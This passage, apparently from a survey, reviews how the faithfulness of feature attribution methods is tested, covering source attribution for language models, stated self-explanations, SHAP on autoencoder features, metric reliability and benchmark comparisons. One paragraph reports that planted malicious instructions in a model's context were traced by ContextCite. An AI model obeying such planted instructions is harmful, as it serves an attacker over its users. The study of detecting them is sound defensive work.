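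They ran the corrected tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using two sets of film reviews, one set of yes/no questions (BoolQ) and two open-ended writing tasks. For the writing tasks, they scored every fifth generated token and averaged the results. On sufficiency, the leading methods were within about 0.02 of each other on both models, and only gradient times input was in the top three on both. Nearly all the real methods clearly beat random scores on average, but most of that advantage came from tests in which more than half the text remained.

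Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead is not robust. On one model, the averages ranged from 0.490 to 0.520, and random scores averaged 0.499. On the other, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 and DeepLIFT 0.887, but that lead came entirely from BoolQ, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Scores can exceed 1 because they are divided by Δ₀. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth on that model, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also say their method suits soft tests better than tests that depend on the order of a few top words.

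*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, already uses the uncorrected soft tests. Its developers chose soft tests because they considered complete removal inaccurate. DeepLIFT did best on these tests in their example with film reviews. That result could reflect DeepLIFT's average score as well as its accuracy, so the toolkit's users would need to check how many words each method kept.

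A developer can avoid part of the problem by training the model on text with masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learned to write by filling in such tokens. Because the model saw the mask token throughout training, an evaluator can use it to remove words. Like the masked training that Hase and colleagues used for classifiers, this works only if the developer trains the model this way.

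### Tracing a response to its sources

When a model answers from documents, users often want to know which document an answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of this question. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, as a citation does, while contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads an article and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but the article caused it.

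Cohen-Wang and colleagues test contributive attributions in two ways, usually with sentences as the sources. The top-k drop is the fall in log p(R | C, Q) after deleting the k sources with the highest scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about many deletions. The evaluator draws random sets S of sources to keep and calculates

LDS = rank correlation over sets S of (Σ over i in S of aᵢ, p(R | only the sources in S, Q))

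A score of 1 means that the attributions put all the altered contexts in the right order. The LDS resembles the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, but its sets vary in size. Adding a constant to every attribution therefore changes the result, because it shifts the totals of large sets more than those of small ones.

The paper's attribution method, also called ContextCite, works much like LIME, with random deletions of sources. Its linear model predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the response's probability, p, because a sum of weights can fall outside a probability's range of 0 to 1. The fit uses a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this penalty lets the method work with fewer deletions than there are sources, because a response often depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough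 for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to sources. Attention came close to ContextCite on one model but did badly on the other. The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the context. If a response obeyed one, the planted text was almost certainly its source. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that it can find sources with a large effect, but a successful attack is probably much easier to trace than an ordinary fact.

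The other tests favor the methods they resemble. No method can score higher than leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures that drop for every source. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS, because both use random deletions. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) make this objection in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, and their results mostly fit it. The table shows their results for TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out, TracLLM searches long contexts using similar scores, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal representations.

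| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen 3 8B | LDS, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 0.56 |

As expected, ContextCite has the best LDS on both models, and AttriBoT has the largest drop on Qwen. On Llama, however, ContextCite has a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT. No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, so AttriBoT's shortcuts probably make it less accurate there. A test that matches a method's design is therefore still useful for measuring how well the method implements that design.

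### When the model already knows the answer

When two articles in the context report the same fact, removing either one does not change the model's output, because the other still supplies the fact. A language model may also have learned the fact in training. It can then give the same output without either article, and editing the context cannot remove what the model learned.

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents and compared each model's attributions before and after. The rankings of sources changed considerably. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. They treat the change as a failure, reasoning that a source that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact.

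That complaint is fair for corroborative attribution, but these methods are meant to measure contribution. Once the model can answer without a source, removing the source matters less, so a faithful contributive score should fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this, and say that a statement drawn from the model's memory should not be attributed to any part of the context. Still, Trinh and colleagues describe a real practical danger. A low score can mean either that a document is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents, so someone who discards low-scoring documents may throw away the evidence needed to check the answer. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to tell learned material from new material, the best was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

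They also propose scoring sources by whether the model gets the answer right, instead of by the probability of its wording. Let acc be the accuracy on multiple-choice questions and G = acc(all sources) − acc(none). Then

score = √( [acc(top k only) − acc(none)]/G · [acc(all) − acc(without top k)]/G )

The first factor measures whether the top sources are enough, and the second measures whether they are necessary. With the largest model and the top three of six sources, TracLLM's factors were 1.00 and 0.44, which gives a score of 0.66. TracLLM had the best score in seven of nine settings, although it was rarely the best on the drop or the LDS. The two sets of results come from different datasets, however, so the difference may be due to the data as much as the score.

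*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) introduces a known-answer test for the same problem. The researchers find a value, typically a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, change it throughout the passages, and ask the question again. A model that gives the new value used the passages, while one that repeats the old value answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. On the four larger models, at least 89% of those answers still cited a passage, even though it now contained a different value.

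Abbas and colleagues then measured how well ten attribution methods could separate the two kinds of answer. They used AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random pair of answers, one of each kind, in the right order. Leave-one-out reached only 0.54 to 0.67 on the six models, where 0.5 is chance. The best approach averaged 0.79. It compares the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and most of its information comes from the probabilities without them. They conclude that this approach detects what the model knew, which is not quite the same as what the model used.

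Whether a model relied on the passage or on its memory is known only for the edited passages. One model relied on memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may follow an ordinary passage but reject an absurd one, so the test can't show exactly how often it relied on memory before the edit. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the false date but objected that the source looked wrong.

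### Asking the model for its own attributions

A language model can also be prompted to generate an explanation of which parts of the input mattered. This takes one query, whereas a removal method may need hundreds. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026). They used three models and ten datasets to test decisions about whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. They prompted each model for a decision and a number for every feature, which was either a whole field, such as the price, or a single word. They described what the numbers should represent but not how to calculate them, because they wanted to test what models produce without being given a method.

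Their comparison methods were Lemon and CERTA. Lemon is a version of LIME. CERTA copies values from another record until the decision flips, then scores each field by how often it took part in a flip. To test faithfulness, they removed between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked features and plotted the model's F1, a measure of how well it finds the matching pairs. The table gives the average area under this curve for whole fields, and a lower area is better.

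| Model | Stated, plain prompt | Stated, step-by-step reasoning | Stated, ten examples in prompt | Lemon | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The stated attributions did worse on every model, even with worked examples in the prompt. Part of the gap is expected, because Lemon and CERTA both learn by altering features and checking how the decision changes, as the test does. F1 also doesn't count pairs that the model correctly judges to be different, so removing features from such a pair doesn't affect the score unless it changes the decision. The test is therefore a weak measure of explanations for those decisions.

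Other results don't depend on removal. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings that one model gave for the same decision under different prompts. The average rank correlations were 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. These rankings can't all be accurate unless changing the prompt also changed how the model decided. The models' scores for whole fields were also nearly uncorrelated (0.02 to 0.09) with the average of their scores for the words in those fields.

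Stated attributions rank features poorly, but they can still narrow the search for other methods. Teofili and colleagues collected the features that a model named most often under the three prompts and let CERTA or Lemon alter only those. This hybrid reduced computation by up to a factor of ten, and its areas, between 0.03 and 0.10, were close to those of the full methods.

### Attributions to features inside the model

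The features in an explanation can also come from the language model's internal activity instead of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable idea. An evaluator can change a feature directly and observe what the language model does.

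In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP using 32,768 features from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained a linear classifier on these features to tell positive from negative film reviews, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. Then they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured the change in how likely GPT-2 was to output "wonderful" rather than "awful".

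The size of a feature's SHAP value correlated modestly with the size of the feature's effect (rank correlation 0.26). The correlation for direction, or whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, the correlation was 0.28 for size and again unreliable for direction. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better on that network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so several methods can agree about a feature without being right about its effect.

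The failure on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. For a linear classifier, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in some background texts. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences, which gives

average SHAP value = weight × (average over 2,000 test sentences − average over 100 background sentences)

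Both averages come from random samples of the same reviews, so their expected difference is zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.31 and 0.30 gets +0.02, but if another background sample averaged 0.32 instead of 0.30, the feature would get −0.02. The plain weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.41.

Explanations of single sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero in 100 sentences and looked only at features that were active. For the linear classifier, local SHAP values had an average correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effect on GPT-2 and 0.14 with its direction. Both correlations are low, but the SHAP values were explanations of the classifier, not of GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier would score badly where the classifier relies on features that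 GPT-2 hardly uses to choose the next word.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the opinion, its AUROC was only 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction in 77% of the pairs. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small for an attribution to detect.

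## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

The tests described so far are a small sample of those in use. For *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 publications and kept 362 that proposed a new way to evaluate explanations without human participants. These contain more than 400 metrics, many of them close variants, which the reviewers grouped into 41 families. Faithfulness is the main aim of 18 families and a partial aim of three more. Metrics in the family with the most publications (119) compare explanations with a known or human-drawn answer, and those in the next (75) alter the features that an explanation ranks highly. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. The reviewers did not run the metrics, so the review can't establish which ones work.

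A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Checking this directly would require explanations already known to be right, so researchers mostly check reliability, which is whether a metric gives consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) took this distinction from psychological testing. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos gives consistent results, but they are wrong.

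### Do different images and metrics give the same ranking?

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images. They used saliency, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers much as LRP does, with an edge filter as a control explanation. They compared these using three metrics. The first was AOPC, the average drop in the model's score as pixels are removed, starting with the most relevant. The second was AOPC starting with the least relevant pixels, where a lower value is better. The third was the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop in score when that pixel alone changes.

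To find out whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, they used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give a value of 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, so the rankings disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Part of that agreement came from the edge filter, which nearly always ranked low. Without it, the highest value was 0.37, and the value for the single-pixel correlation was only 0.04 when the average colour replaced the pixels.

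A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform on the next image. But a low α may not be caused by a flaw in the metric. On the loan model, occlusion and Shapley values give different attributions for an applicant with two guarantors, but both give (1, 0, 0.4) for an applicant with only one. Even an exact metric would therefore give the two methods different scores only for the applicant with two guarantors.

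Tomsett and colleagues also found that the metrics disagreed with one another. With the average colour as the replacement, gradient times input was the best method when the most relevant pixels were replaced first and the worst when the least relevant were replaced first. The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the least-relevant-first test. Both give low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative values to pixels that count against the prediction, so these pixels were replaced first in that test. Replacing them should raise the model's score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, gradient times input and SHAP both beat a random order.

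Some apparent agreement between tests is also misleading. For SHAP, the AOPC values from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. But a high value is good for one order and bad for the other, so if these were the raw values, SHAP tended to do well on one test for the images where it did badly on the other. The photographs of frogs fit this pattern. We would expect this if the network's score for a frog falls easily whatever is removed. Both metrics would then depend on how fragile the prediction is, which has nothing to do with the explanation.

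These results come from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) later found that faithfulness metrics also disagree on tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations, nearly as often as two coin flips would. One metric passed more explanations than the other, but that alone would account for disagreement on only about 19%.

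Scores can also depend more on the data than on the explanation. Pereira and colleagues concluded from their 32 tabular datasets that the complexity of a dataset and the distribution of its features seem to be the main influences on explanation scores. One of their five metrics measures how widely an attribution spreads importance across features. Its scores depend on the dataset partly because their maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for a dataset with 4 features and 7.5 for one with 1,776. These scores are therefore only comparable within a dataset.

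### Which metrics are redundant?

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 metrics by how they ranked nine attribution methods and three control explanations. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one. For each pair of metrics they calculated Kendall's τ, which without ties is

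τ = (p − q) / (p + q)

where p is the number of pairs of methods that both metrics put in the same order and q is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means that 95% of the pairs match.

Maximum and average sensitivity, two measures of stability, had a τ between 0.88 and 1.0. They differ only in whether they take the largest change or the average, so their agreement makes one of them redundant but isn't evidence that either measures stability. But no pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated on all three combinations of network and dataset. With white as the reference value, pixel flipping and a monotonicity metric had a τ of −0.67, so they ranked most pairs of methods in opposite orders.

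Low agreement between metrics doesn't prove that any of them is broken. Shanklin and colleagues point out that checking whether metrics converge can validate different estimates of one agreed quantity, and that most faithfulness metrics test different claims. It is more worrying when a single metric gives inconsistent rankings. For pixel flipping, some changes of reference value reduced the correlation between rankings to below 0.2. The correlation stayed above 0.85 for selectivity, which removes patches instead of single pixels. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different kinds of metric and reporting where their results differ.

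### Can a metric tell a real explanation from a random one?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a film review on which two metrics gave contradictory results. LIME's explanation came first of four on one metric and last on the other. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity:

D = P(the metric scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

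Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the researchers paired real attributions from LIME, occlusion, saliency and integrated gradients with random ones, and assumed that the real one in each pair was more faithful. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, one built on the language model BERT and the other a small convolutional network (CNN).

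| Metric | What it measures | D, BERT | D, CNN | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability when top words go | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop when only top words stay | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between importance and probability as words are added | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Importance correlation | Correlation between importance and the effect of removing a word | 67% | 71% | 87 |
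| Decision flip, fraction | Share of top words to delete before the class changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word | Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8% | 10% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few model runs. The metric in the last row scores far below chance because most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The metric gives only 0 or 1, and deleting one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations in a pair usually get 0. The metric is therefore uninformative for most texts, but it doesn't usually score random explanations above real ones.

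The other percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the quality of the real attributions. If 15% of the real attributions were less faithful than their random partners, a perfect metric would score only 85%. Chan and colleagues prove that the error in diagnosticity is no larger than the share of wrongly labelled pairs, but that share is unknown. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency may also have higher diagnosticity because they delete words, as LIME and occlusion do.

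Even a high score would show only that a metric can pass an easy test. Suppose a metric rewarded attributions for ranking "amazingly" above "the" and never queried the model. It would probably score most real attributions above random ones, although it would measure plausibility instead of faithfulness.

A stricter check requires pairs of explanations with independent evidence about which one is more faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend diagnosticity to written explanations. If a model outputs that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer, a faithful explanation has to give that reason. Alternatively, Chan and colleagues suggest using a model whose correct explanation can be derived, such as linear regression.

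### When control explanations score well

Stassin and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on three control explanations: a random map, an edge filter, and a bright spot in the middle of the image. They expected every metric to rank all three near the bottom, but none did so consistently. With ResNet-50, pixel flipping and selectivity ranked the random map highly. One monotonicity metric ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

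The random map's success is the clearest sign of a problem, because its ranking of pixels contains no information about the image or the model. It probably succeeds because scattered black pixels make the image out-of-distribution, so the score falls even if the pixels were unimportant. The result for the central spot is harder to interpret, because the spot may cover many of the pixels that the network relies on. If it does, a valid faithfulness metric should give it a somewhat better score, even though nobody should use a fixed spot to explain a model.

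For other kinds of metric, a good score for a control explanation can be correct. The central spot, like any constant explanation, gets a perfect score for stability. But the edge filter was among the best on the local Lipschitz estimate, which surprised Stassin and colleagues because small disturbances create new edges. An evaluator has to work out what score a valid metric would give each control before treating the actual score as evidence.

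### Does the score respond to damage?

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics without assuming that any explanation is correct. Its framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the input or the model's weights, recomputes the explanation and scores it again. A trivial disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, and a disruptive one changes it. To disturb the weights, for example, MetaQuantus multiplies each one by a random number centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for a trivial disturbance and 2 for a disruptive one.

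The framework gives each metric an overall score, which is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- The average p-value from a statistical test comparing the scores before and after a trivial disturbance, which should be high.
- One minus the same p-value for a disruptive disturbance.
- The share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a trivial disturbance.
- The share of explanations that score worse after a disruptive disturbance.

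They tested ten metrics on ImageNet, using three explanation methods. The table shows results for seven of the metrics, averaged over disturbances to the input and to the weights.

| Metric | Ranks kept after trivial disturbance | Scores worse after disruption | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Weight randomisation test | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
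| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Entropy of the attribution | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Faithfulness correlation's score of 0.34 is about what chance would produce, since each of three methods shuffled at random keeps its rank a third of the time. A disturbance too small to change the prediction completely scrambled this metric's ranking. Hedström and colleagues point to the metric's known sensitivity to its settings. Another possible reason is that it estimates a correlation from random sets of pixels, which may differ between runs.

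In the pointing game, even a badly disrupted explanation can score a hit if the object fills much of the picture. Hedström and colleagues therefore advise against relying heavily on metrics that compare a heat map with an object's outline.

When a trivial disturbance moves a metric's values up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric with any random variation can therefore score at most about 0.88 overall, so a score below 1 is not in itself a reason to mark a metric down.

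The disruption test also assumes that a faithfulness score should change when the model is disrupted, which is doubtful. Take the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1). Occlusion gives the attribution (3, 1), which exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature. If random noise turns the model into −2x₁ + 4x₂, occlusion gives (−2, 4), which is just as accurate for the new model. A valid faithfulness metric should give both explanations the same perfect score, but MetaQuantus would count the lack of change as a failure. Expecting a change is more reasonable for the pointing game, because a damaged network may no longer use the object at all.

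Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. The entropy metric, for example, ranked the methods identically after every trivial disturbance, but it never compares the attribution with the model's behaviour.

### Training an explanation to pass the test

If insertion and deletion areas measure faithfulness, a method could simply produce the attribution with the best areas. Møller and colleagues do this with a method called Ra-NEM. They leave the model being explained unchanged and train a second network, which reads the model's internal representations and outputs an attribution. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

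1. The second network gives every pixel a number.
2. The program picks a random k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy.
3. The original model processes the altered image.
4. The second network's weights change so as to raise the probability of the class that the model originally predicted.

The insertion area averages the model's score over every possible k, so the score at a random k is an unbiased estimate of that area. Ranking pixels normally provides no useful gradient for training, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the attribution before sorting it and compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the cut-off.

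They trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. The score below is the insertion area minus the deletion area. NEMt, an earlier method, also trains a second network, but that network finds a small set of important pixels instead of ranking all pixels.

| Model explained | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
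| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM had the highest average, but its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on the vision transformer did not reach the significance threshold of p < 0.001. On VGG16 it came fifth. So training on a test doesn't guarantee the best score on it, because the second network has to predict a good ranking for images it has never seen, while RISE queries the model again for each image. Ra-NEM was much faster, though, averaging 0.004 seconds to RISE's 12.8.

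Møller and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts these areas as a measure of faithfulness should be willing to optimise them. They also see the areas as generalising a common goal for explanations, which is to preserve the prediction with as few features as possible. They vary the replacement and the number of pixels during training to answer the objection that removal tests depend on arbitrary settings. Their best evidence comes from a version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise. It scored almost the same as the full version on ConvNeXt (0.465) in a test that used zeros and blurring, so Ra-NEM has learned more than how to exploit one replacement.

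Ra-NEM's other good results are weaker evidence that its attributions are right. On ResNet-50, replacing 17% of the input in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class, compared with 24% for RISE, but this is another removal test that uses zeros, as Ra-NEM's training did. Ra-NEM also had the best average stability and passed a randomisation test. Those two tests are independent of the training target, but they don't check whether the attribution is right.

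*Unifying VXAI* raises the concern, known as Goodhart's law, that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method optimises it. For example, a network trained to get the best insertion area for the loan model would learn to rank one guarantor first and the other last, although the loan model treats them identically. That order does worst on the usual deletion test. Møller and colleagues show that a single order is best for both areas, but their deletion formula, unlike the usual test, removes the least important features first.

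A trained explainer could also learn to create evidence through the shape of its mask. Ra-NEM often highlights the outline of a dog or a hammer, which Møller and colleagues take to mean that the model relies on the outline. But a thin line of pixels on a blank background forms a drawing, which the model may recognise even if it used something else in the original photograph. An evaluator could check this by applying the same mask to an unrelated photograph. If the model still predicts "hammer", the evidence comes from the mask.

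## Which methods come out ahead in large comparisons, and how firm is the order?

Large benchmarks put many attribution methods through the same tests on the same data. They can't be more valid than their metrics, but they show that a method usually doesn't keep its lead when the model, the data or the metric changes.

### Benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues used *OpenXAI* to compare six methods and a random control on eight tabular datasets. They explained the predictions of a logistic regression model and a small neural network on up to 1,000 test inputs from each dataset. On PGI, which measures how far the prediction moves when noise disturbs the top features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did best on average.

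They also scored explanations of the logistic regression models against a known answer. On home-equity credit records, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 1.00 with that answer. LIME had 0.95, while SHAP and gradient times input had 0.29. The known answer must have ranked features by weight, so this test, like PGI, puts methods that measure contributions at a disadvantage.

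The perfect score for integrated gradients is surprising. In a logistic regression, its attributions are proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the standard form also ranks features by contribution. It can match the weights on every input only if the software omitted the multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which makes it a different method.

Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, got nearly the opposite result for SHAP. They removed features in order of importance and correlated the attributions with the effect on the model. SHAP beat LIME on this measure for five of the six models they trained on the Adult income and German credit data. LIME beat SHAP on all six in fidelity, which measures how accurately a simple model imitates the original. But they tested LIME's simple model on the same samples LIME had used to fit it, and they had to build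 one for SHAP from its attributions because SHAP doesn't produce one.

In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) compared methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with nine networks, and on film reviews with five language models. The table shows their results for one network, ResNet-50. The area between curves is the same measure as SRG, which compares the two removal orders. Consensus measures how similar an attribution is to the average of the same method's attributions for all nine networks. For the last row, they trained the network to respond to a patch planted in the image.

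| Metric | Better | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Higher | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.599 |
| Area between curves | Higher | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.008 |
| Consensus | Higher | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 | – |
| Infidelity | Lower | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 | 3.015 |
| Planted patch | Higher | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.078 |

Each of the three methods scores best in at least one row. To get a single order, Li and colleagues standardised each metric (subtracting the methods' mean and dividing by their standard deviation) and added up the results, with infidelity counted negatively. Grad-CAM came first with a total of 1.2. But standardising makes a tiny gap count as much as a large one, and Grad-CAM's lead depends on the difference between 1.000 and 0.998 in the last row. Without that row, its total falls to about 0 and SmoothGrad leads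 with 0.5.

The order also changed between closely related networks. Integrated gradients led on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, deeper versions of ResNet-50. Bidirectional Explanations, a method for transformers that three of the benchmark's authors helped develop, led on all four vision transformers. On the language models, LIME and integrated gradients each led twice and Bidirectional Explanations once, while SmoothGrad came last every time.

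*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) describes LATEC, a benchmark that extended such comparisons to 3D volumes and point clouds. LATEC groups 20 metrics under faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and ranks methods separately on each of the three, so that a method's stable, simple heat maps can't offset low faithfulness.

### DocXEval: explaining models that read documents

The most recent large comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 explanation methods on models that process scanned documents, such as receipts, forms and letters. It used 17 metrics and eight datasets, with tasks that involved classifying a document, labeling each of its words, or answering a question about it. Of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa use only the words and their order, LiLT also uses the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses the words, layout and image.

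They chose the reference value for each kind of input by trying several replacements on a random 10% to 80% of the features and keeping the one that harmed the model's performance least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from the input looking strange. For text, this favoured the mask token. The reasoning is sound if all the candidates remove the same amount of information. That is more plausible for a whole word than for a patch of an image, because a patch of the average page may look much like the blank paper it replaces and so remove less information.

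Occlusion had the best average rank for faithfulness across the combinations of dataset and model, followed by raw attention (the model's own attention weights), feature ablation and integrated gradients. Feature ablation removes one word or patch at a time, while occlusion slides a larger window across the input. Occlusion and raw attention were also among the top four for stability, for simplicity, and for basic properties such as completeness. Saliency, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and DeepLIFT ranked near the bottom on most metrics.

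Two metrics did little to separate the methods here. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the model score rises at every step as features are added back from least to most important, and 0 otherwise. A single small dip results in a 0, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues used a version that replaces the whole input with a noisy reference, which Gevaert and colleagues describe as a robust form of completeness. This version therefore mainly checks the total of the attributions and barely tests how a method divides that total among features.

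The best-ranked methods also give conflicting results. For LayoutLMv3 on one large classification dataset, the image supplied 83% of the most important features according to raw attention, 59% according to occlusion and 18% according to integrated gradients. A developer deciding whether the model needs the image could reach different conclusions depending on the method.

### Which findings recur?

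| Comparison | Data | Measure | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Tables | Effect of adding noise to the top features | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME |
| Naretto and colleagues | Tables | Correlation with the effect of removing features | SHAP |
| Li and colleagues | Photographs, three ResNets | Total of five metrics | Integrated gradients on two, Grad-CAM on one |
| Li and colleagues | Photographs, four vision transformers | Total of five metrics | Bidirectional Explanations |
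| Li and colleagues | Film reviews, five language models | Total of several metrics | LIME, integrated gradients |
| Saifullah and colleagues | Scanned documents | Average rank on faithfulness metrics | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |

No method does best in every comparison. The gradient does best in the first row but is among the worst on documents, and SmoothGrad ties for first on tabular data but comes last on film reviews. Much of this fits what Han and colleagues found in 2022, that gradient-based methods do better when a test adds noise, while contribution-based methods do better when it removes features.

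Integrated gradients has the most consistent record, having done well in several of these comparisons. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) found that it beat or tied with KernelSHAP on nine tabular datasets. They expected it to do well because their test replaced one feature at a time with its average value, which integrated gradients also used as its baseline.

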